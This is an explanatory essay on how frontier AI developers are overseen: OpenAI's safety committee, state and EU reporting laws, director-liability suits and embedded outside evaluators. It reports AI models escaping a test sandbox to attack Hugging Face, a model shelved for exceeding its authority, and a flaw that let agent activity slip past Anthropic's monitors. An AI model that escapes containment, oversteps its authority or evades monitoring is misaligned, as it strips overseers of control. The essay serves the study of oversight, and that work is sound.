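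In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that by joining he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices. Since he published this on the day he joined, he is unlikely to approve a dangerous model just to avoid disagreeing with colleagues. But he is only one member, and OpenAI has not explained the voting rules that determine whether he and Kolter could halt a release against the wishes of the others.

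Christiano's appointment also bears on the requirement that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the chair serve only on the foundation's board. Delaware's summary calls for two directors who are not on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano satisfy that. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing a newcomer would not count, and one of the directors on both boards had to leave the company's board. If it means a director at the time of the deadline, Christiano qualifies. Both readings fit the clause's purpose equally well, but the first would have reduced the overlap between the boards more.

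### Whether the committee has used its power

The best evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for information before its final review had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

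The committee has therefore slowed releases, and OpenAI's managers have complied. But Kolter described requests for delay, and there is no public record of the committee ordering a halt over management's objection. The models he meant and the committee's concerns are also unknown. Both delays may predate the October 2025 agreements, since he had already chaired the committee for more than a year by then.

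Three decisions in August and September 2026 resemble further uses of the veto. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company was tightening its safeguards because of the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. eWeek reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

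OpenAI announced the pause in the company's name, and Not For Private Gain does not attribute it to the committee either. Management could have reached the decision by applying the company's Preparedness Framework, which requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified strong enough safeguards. The committee may have asked for the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

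In late September OpenAI temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models after further security concerns. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions the halt but does not identify who ordered it.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September, came closest to the committee's explicit power, because it concerned a release. Saachi Jain, an OpenAI employee, gave the public explanation in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily on a task. The new model gave up less easily than its predecessors but exceeded its authority too often. CBS News attributes the decision to OpenAI and mentions no role for the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a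 good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that the company made it alone, and objected that a private company should not have such a choice. The phrase does not identify who inside OpenAI made the decision.

Even if the committee was behind all three decisions, they would be a weak test of its veto, because management publicly supported each one. A veto is needed when the chief executive wants to go ahead with a release and the committee objects. No such conflict between the committee and Altman is publicly known.

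### The assessment of September 2026

Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain reviewed how well OpenAI was keeping its promises. The authors work for two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. Their ratings are nevertheless fairly restrained. These are the ones that bear most directly on the committee:

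| Commitment | Rating | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff assigned to oversight |
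| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' commercial ties |
| A second director sits only on the foundation's board | To be determined | Nobody appointed yet |

The complaint about resources is the most persuasive. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and it had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Without its own staff, the committee has to judge a model largely on evidence prepared by the people who want to release it.

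The doubt about whether directors consider only the mission has less support. Not For Private Gain infers it mainly from how badly the Hugging Face incident went. Before the attack, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity by its models but decided they did not have to stop the evaluation. That was a serious mistake, but people who care only about safety can also misread a warning. The assessment's stronger point is that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI did say that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

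The assessment also criticises the Preparedness Framework, the rules that the committee oversees. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but it designated Astra as Critical in cyber capability without having done so. The framework was 17 months old and did not reflect the power to halt releases that the attorneys general had negotiated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it. In the meantime, OpenAI had to devise safeguards for its most dangerous model as it went along, so the committee had no agreed standard to hold the company to.

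Christiano's appointment, announced on 9 September, addressed the complaint about a second director, at least under Delaware's wording. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents, and according to Сизов, OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety after them. The attorneys general had promised in 2025 to watch the company closely, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings had said her office was willing to go to court. But by September 2026 nothing was public about how often they met with OpenAI or what they discussed, so outsiders could not tell whether the attorneys general had raised any of these problems.

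The agreements require OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain called for the first one, due about a year after the restructuring, to disclose when the committee had used its authority, what it had learned about the incidents and what staff it had. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contract and the foundation's Class N rights would survive a stock-market listing, which the company was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. A listing could not remove the Class N rights without the foundation's consent, but nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general would have 21 days' notice of any material reduction in those rights.

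## The case for oversight by regulators and courts

The attorneys general could obtain promises from OpenAI because a charity controls it, but they had no similar leverage over Google, Meta or xAI. Oversight that each company designs or negotiates for itself will vary and will probably be weakest where the founders care least about safety. A statute applies to every developer that meets its definition, including those whose leaders would never have created a trust or a safety committee.

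Uniform rules also reduce competitive pressure. A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and several developers have written this worry into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Google DeepMind and Meta judge a model's danger partly by comparing it with what is already available. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Under such policies, one company's lower standards give the others a reason to lower theirs. An internal overseer can't solve this because it has no power over rival companies, but a law can hold all of them to the same standard.

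A company cannot dismiss a judge or an attorney general, and voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois. Those attorneys general can ask a court to fine a developer, while Anthropic's trustees can only replace directors. The risk of a fine gives managers a reason to be careful before a release.

### How few developers describe oversight by their boards

The case for external oversight would be weaker if most developers had strong internal overseers. Stelling and colleagues looked for them in twelve companies' safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These are published policies for handling catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

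The researchers found board-level oversight of risk at only three of the twelve companies. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on this criterion. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received safety reports but had no designated risk committee, though it had one by the time of its listing. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic was also the only company with a clear oversight body outside the board, its trust. Under the policy the researchers assessed, the trust received the company's decision to deploy a model, and the report behind it, before deployment.

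On governance as a whole, Google DeepMind scored 12%, Meta 15% and xAI 16%. A company that adopted the group's best commitment on each governance point would have scored 75%. Most AI developers have not promised to have risk committees and internal auditors. They wouldn't have to invent these, because boards in banking and aviation have long had them.

The scores measure only what companies have put in writing. Google's directors may supervise safety closely without the framework mentioning it. But outsiders can't rely on an arrangement that nobody has described, and a company can remove a description it gave voluntarily. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, while the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

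### What the reporting laws require

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts to work out a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The resulting law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

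All three state laws address catastrophic risk. Like the other two, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

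The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of the model's catastrophic risks. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing a code of practice, which requires the developer to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way.

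| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer files | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Notice that a model is covered, framework, model report and incident reports |
| With whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, and the attorney general for incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
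| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Concluding that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning of the incident | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
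| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None | None on safety grounds | None reported, with enforcement through civil penalties | Can require its restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the number of hours allowed. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the period starts as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion. California counts from discovery but doesn't define the term, so managers could argue that they had discovered nothing until their investigation was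 complete. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the 72-hour limit without explaining when it begins. The technology supplier Carahsoft, in *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), says it begins when the developer learns of the incident.

California and New York define an incident narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. If a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, that counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many near misses will therefore never be reported to the state, although they are often the best warning of an accident.

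None of the three state laws requires approval before a release. A developer may publish its report on a model on the day of the model's release, so officials can learn of the risks when the public does. The confidential summaries might alert them sooner if the developer's staff are already using the model. But SB 53 would give an official who read an alarming summary no power to keep the model off the market.

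New York's rule comes closest to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not the safety of its models, so a company that filed it correctly could still release a dangerous model.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This is the closest outside equivalent to the veto held by OpenAI's safety committee, though it will mainly be used against models already on the European market. Withdrawal works well for a model that the company runs on its own servers, but is much less effective once the company has published the weights.

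The penalties differ even more than the powers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to California's heaviest duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company racing closely with rivals might accept such a fine as a cost of releasing a model early. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

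Illinois has gone further than the other states by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access to the company and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. An auditor can discover that a company has not done what it told the state, which an official who only reads the company's filings may miss. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a compliance audit, and the developer itself hires the auditor. The audit checks whether the company followed the rules, not whether its next model is safe.

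California also lets some employees report dangers without going through their managers. If employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director, that director need not receive the report. Sharing the reports also helps internal oversight, because it gives independent directors some information that managers did not select.

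### The White House accord

Congress has passed no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

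The internal controls are the company's own procedures for keeping its models safe. The auditor checks these procedures, and the board committee makes directors responsible for safety. Such a committee could be a real improvement at a company whose framework doesn't mention its board, but the accord gives the committee no legal power that the board didn't already have.

How much the audits achieve will depend on who receives the findings. The board committee is the obvious recipient. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but because it is voluntary, it gives neither that person nor the public a legal right to demand an auditor's report. If an auditor found that a company had skipped the tests it promised, the directors could act on this, but outsiders would depend on the company to tell them.

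The accord may still have legal effects its signatories did not intend, because stockholders could use a critical audit against directors in a lawsuit over failed oversight.

### Suing directors for failed oversight

Lawyers call directors' duty to oversee legal compliance the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate disputes. Directors breach the duty if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Stockholders who sue must prove bad faith rather than mere carelessness, and for two decades courts dismissed most of these suits at an early stage.

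*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened such suits. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had food safety manuals, and government inspectors visited its plants. According to the complaint, however, its board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject and did not require managers to report problems to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors could not leave it entirely to managers.

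The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The complaint described a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular reports on it. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both rulings concerned only whether the suits could continue, so neither court decided whether the directors were liable. But the rulings gave boards a strong reason to put safety on their agendas.

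The dangers of its models are surely mission critical for a frontier developer, and a board that never discussed them would resemble Blue Bell's. Even so, courts are much more willing to blame directors for ignoring a legal requirement than for taking a business risk that ended badly. The state reporting laws therefore matter beyond their small fines. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, directors who make no attempt to monitor compliance are neglecting a legal requirement. A breach that costs the company $1 million in fines could support a suit against its directors for far more. The company's charter can't protect them, since bad faith is a breach of the duty of loyalty.

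The threat of a Caremark suit leads boards to set up committees and hold meetings, but it is much less effective at preventing bad decisions. A board that receives regular safety reports, asks questions and then approves a reckless release has probably satisfied the Caremark duty. Stockholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and people injured by a model would need to bring a separate claim. The suits are also slow. The Boeing ruling came nearly three years after the first crash.

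### Inspecting a company's records

Stockholders usually need documents before they can bring such a suit. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets them inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing they have a credible basis to suspect. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

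The plaintiffs in both *Marchand* and the Boeing case had used this right to obtain board documents, so they could point out how little the minutes contained about safety. At an AI developer, a similar request might reveal whether the directors had discussed a model before its release and what managers had told them about its tests.

Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. The right now covers mainly formal records, such as minutes and the materials directors received for their meetings, so a stockholder will rarely see the messages in which engineers argued about a test result. Managers might respond by putting less in writing for the board, but this would be risky after *Marchand*, because a court may treat the absence of any record as a sign that the directors did nothing.

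Anthropic's listing has made this right more widely available, since anyone can now buy a share. OpenAI is still private, so only its existing shareholders could make such a request. Either company can usually insist on confidentiality, so what a shareholder learns may not reach the public until it appears in a lawsuit.

### Who may sue a public benefit corporation

A suit claiming that a PBC's directors struck the wrong balance between profit and the public interest is harder to bring, because the plaintiffs must hold a minimum stake. In a private company such as OpenAI, the minimum is 2% of the shares, which was worth about $10 billion at OpenAI's restructuring, when the company was valued at about $500 billion. Apart from the foundation, only very large investors could reach that threshold. If the foundation sued, most of its directors would be challenging their own decisions.

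Anthropic's listing has lowered the threshold for suing to $2 million in shares, which a small investment fund or a wealthy critic could afford. Either could claim that the board had sacrificed the public interest for profit, a claim that *Drakes Landing*, the first ruling on PBC directors' duties, did not test. Winning would still be difficult because the law defers heavily to informed and disinterested directors.

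The threshold applies only to suits over the balance of interests, so it should not prevent a smaller stockholder from suing over a failure of oversight. A critic with a few shares may do better to argue that the board ignored a safety law than that it gave too little weight to the public's interests.

### Attorneys general and charitable assets

Charities have no owners who could sue a careless or dishonest board, so the law gives this task to the attorney general. The attorney general can investigate how a charity uses its assets and ask a court to keep them for their intended purpose. The attorneys general used this authority to negotiate their agreements with OpenAI, though no judge ruled on the terms.

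The power covers charitable assets, not AI. It extends to safety decisions at OpenAI because safety is part of the charity's mission and control of the company is one of the charity's most valuable assets. Anthropic, Google and Meta have never been charities, so an attorney general would need to rely on another law if one of them planned a reckless release.

### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Elon Musk sued as a private plaintiff to protect OpenAI's original purpose. He claimed Sam Altman had broken a promise to keep the organisation a nonprofit, and wanted the court to dismantle its for-profit arm and remove Altman. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge said she would have dismissed the case herself, according to a commentary in Fortune by Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

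The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the new structure served the public, and the safety of OpenAI's models was never part of the claim. The verdict is therefore not an endorsement of the restructuring, and it does not stop the attorneys general from enforcing their own agreements with the company.

The trial was still useful to outsiders because insiders had to answer questions under oath. Zico Kolter testified about delays that the safety committee had requested, which no reporting law had required OpenAI to disclose. But the public learned this only because a wealthy man with a grievance chose to sue, and regulators can't count on such lawsuits.

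Gadinis thinks the trial focused on the wrong question. He objects to any system in which safety depends on having the right person in charge, and would rather courts examined how AI companies make their safety decisions. Companies would have to get expert input on their policies, document that input and their reasons, make named senior officers responsible for the policies, and report audits to an independent board committee. He compares this with how courts already review a board's decision to sell a company.

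His proposal suits judges, who can tell whether directors heard from experts and gave reasons, even if they can't evaluate a model. It would also require much more of directors than the Caremark duty does. But a company can follow a careful procedure and still reach a dangerous decision, especially if everyone involved wants to release the model.

### Whether officials can judge what companies tell them

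Gadinis prefers this approach partly because he considers regulators "years behind" the technology. The states' choice of agencies partly supports his view. California sends incident reports to an office that handles emergencies, and New York has put its new office inside a department that supervises banks and insurers. Neither agency has a background in testing AI models, and both will start from documents the companies write.

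The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

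The frameworks are often too vague to enforce. The twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for stating its acceptable level of risk in terms outsiders could check. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The researchers conclude that the frameworks currently work better for a company's own learning than for holding it to account, and note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating one.

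Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks can therefore encourage them to make weaker promises. A developer that promises to halt training at a certain threshold can be fined if it carries on, while one that promises only to consider halting is much less likely to be. Companies can easily weaken their promises. The August 2025 version of xAI's framework replaced many uses of "would" with "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. California requires a company to publish and justify such a change, but allows it 30 days to do so. Illinois's auditors will face the same difficulty, since they can't find a company in breach of a promise that doesn't commit it to anything.

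The public can do little to help officials spot problems. CalMatters (2025) reported that people cannot obtain the incident reports through public records requests, and that even the versions California shares with legislators may be redacted. From 2027 the state will publish an annual report, but with the incidents anonymised and combined. New York's first report is due in 2028. Secrecy is sensible for details that would help an attacker, but it also means voters can't easily judge whether officials are doing their job.

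Some of this can be fixed. New York can charge large developers for the full cost of its office, and a company that pays late faces consequences, so it can't weaken the office by withholding money. The office can also write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It could use those rules to specify what a useful report contains. The EU's law already lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model to evaluate it, so officials don't have to rely entirely on the developer's description.

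A company also faces legal risks when regulators depend on its account. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An official without technical training can still compare a company's filing with what an employee or auditor reports, and ask a court to punish a lie.

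Internal overseers also depend largely on what the company tells them. A regulator with a budget and a team of engineers could understand a model better than OpenAI's part-time committee or Anthropic's trustees. But the American state laws don't give a regulator the right to examine a model before its release, or to stop the release if the examination goes badly.

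## The case for outside supervisors stationed inside the company

The third camp wants outsiders to work inside the developer, where they could examine a model while staff were still training it. The outsiders would not answer to the chief executive, and ideally the company would not pay them.

The main reason to station supervisors inside the company is that much of the danger now arises before a model is released. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. How much damage depends partly on the company's monitoring and security, which an outsider can't inspect by sending the model questions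 over the internet.

An early trial supports this argument. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found, in which changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. According to METR's *Updates*, a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with the safety group Redwood Research and published in October, also uncovered new vulnerabilities.

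### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to permanently hosting outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have the same access as an employee and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", but neither Amodei nor Altman offered evaluators the power to stop anything.

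*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. One of the two people said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

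On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms for hosting six METR employees. They now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when enough is at stake. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models behave as intended.

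METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far. These terms come close to what Amodei promised. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it reserves this right with new evaluators while they get to know its models and build a working relationship. But a new evaluator hoping for better terms later has a reason to soften its first report.

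OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase involving four organisations. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will search for gaps in the company's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

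Apollo faces tighter restrictions at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

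Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't justify calling the access employee-like. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well, but also concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

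### How independent the evaluators are

METR takes no payment for this work, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Individuals, foundations and public bodies fund it through donations, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million. Anthropic therefore can't punish METR by cutting its income, but it could still cut METR's access to its models, and the money would be of little use without that access.

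Some of the other evaluators are closer to the companies. Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and Faculty hardly meets that standard when its parent has a deal of this size. At OpenAI, Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's role much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

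Both companies choose their own evaluators, and the teams are small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and may spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation supports his view. METR and Redwood had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

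An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and, within limits, the public, but can't halt a release. Charnock and colleagues would add a formal route to people with more authority. Serious concerns would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and to a government body if nobody inside resolved them. At OpenAI this would be a considerable improvement even if nobody gained new powers, because the evaluators' technical staff would be reporting to a committee that can already halt a release but seems to have no technical staff of its own. At Anthropic the report would go to trustees who can only replace directors.

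### From evaluator to supervisor

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose giving embedded outsiders a veto. Three of the four authors are researchers in Scandinavia, and the fourth, Martin McKee, works at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. They consider embedded evaluators a good step, but liken an evaluator who can only publish to an auditor whose report arrives after the training run. They would replace evaluators with an independent team inside each developer. The team would have the same access as an employee, independent funding and the authority to halt a defined set of actions.

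The money would come from a pooled fund. All participating developers would contribute and an independent body would administer it, so no developer would directly pay its own supervisors. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each contribution would be a large part of the total. A developer could put pressure on the fund's administrators by threatening to leave, unless the fund held reserves or contributions were binding for several years.

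A supervisor would first raise a concern with a named senior person at the developer. If that person did not settle it, the concern would go to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The power to halt comes at the end of this path and covers a short, published list of actions. The proposal's examples are starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed testing environment). The person who holds this power would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

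The last example needs rewording. Rosenbacke and colleagues justify it with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. But nobody at OpenAI had decided to let the agents out, so a supervisor would have had no decision to veto. The supervisor would have needed the right to shut down a test already in progress, which should be listed separately.

Some dangers require action before the board can respond. If a supervisor learns on Monday that monitoring for a group of agents is broken, and the company plans to connect them to the internet on Thursday, three rounds of escalation will probably take too long. The proposal therefore includes a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal for the developer. This division is sensible because a single supervisor can act at once but can't block a product for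 months. It works only if the independent body can meet before the stop expires, and the proposal leaves both time limits to a later contract.

That contract would also have to specify what evidence a stop requires. Supervisors would serve fixed terms, declare their interests and take technical advice from outside the developer. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to publish their name and reasons. Supervisors would also have to record their decisions not to act, which someone else would review.

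The stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not be at a disadvantage. This means that any developer whose signature was needed could delay the whole scheme. Until then, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each developer only to publish facts including who can stop what, who can override them, and how long each model took to build and to check.

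They acknowledge several unsolved problems and don't claim that the governance theories they draw on prove their measures would work. A threshold set too low would interrupt safe work, and one set too high would allow dangerous work to continue. Supervisors would depend on the developer for access and often for help in understanding what they saw, and many would have worked for a developer before or would do so later. A veto would also be useless if nobody had the technical means to shut the system down.

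Three of the four authors declare that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends, so they might benefit if developers adopted it. This interest is more relevant to their call for detailed records of decisions than to their case for a veto. They received no funding for the paper. They used Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help with drafts, and all four are made by companies they want supervised.

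### How bank supervisors work

The proposal is modelled on bank supervision. Bank supervisors station staff inside large banks and pay them from state funds or a levy on the whole industry. If the supervisors see something worrying, they first ask the bank about it. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they can warn the bank, then order it to freeze a product, withhold a dividend or raise more capital. As a last resort, they can withdraw its licence.

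Supervisors use the mild measures far more often than the severe ones. A bank that receives a critical letter will usually fix the problem because it knows that severe measures may follow. Embedded evaluators don't have this threat behind their letters, though the prospect of an embarrassing public report may partly replace it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners but admits, according to Clubic, that the parallel is imperfect.

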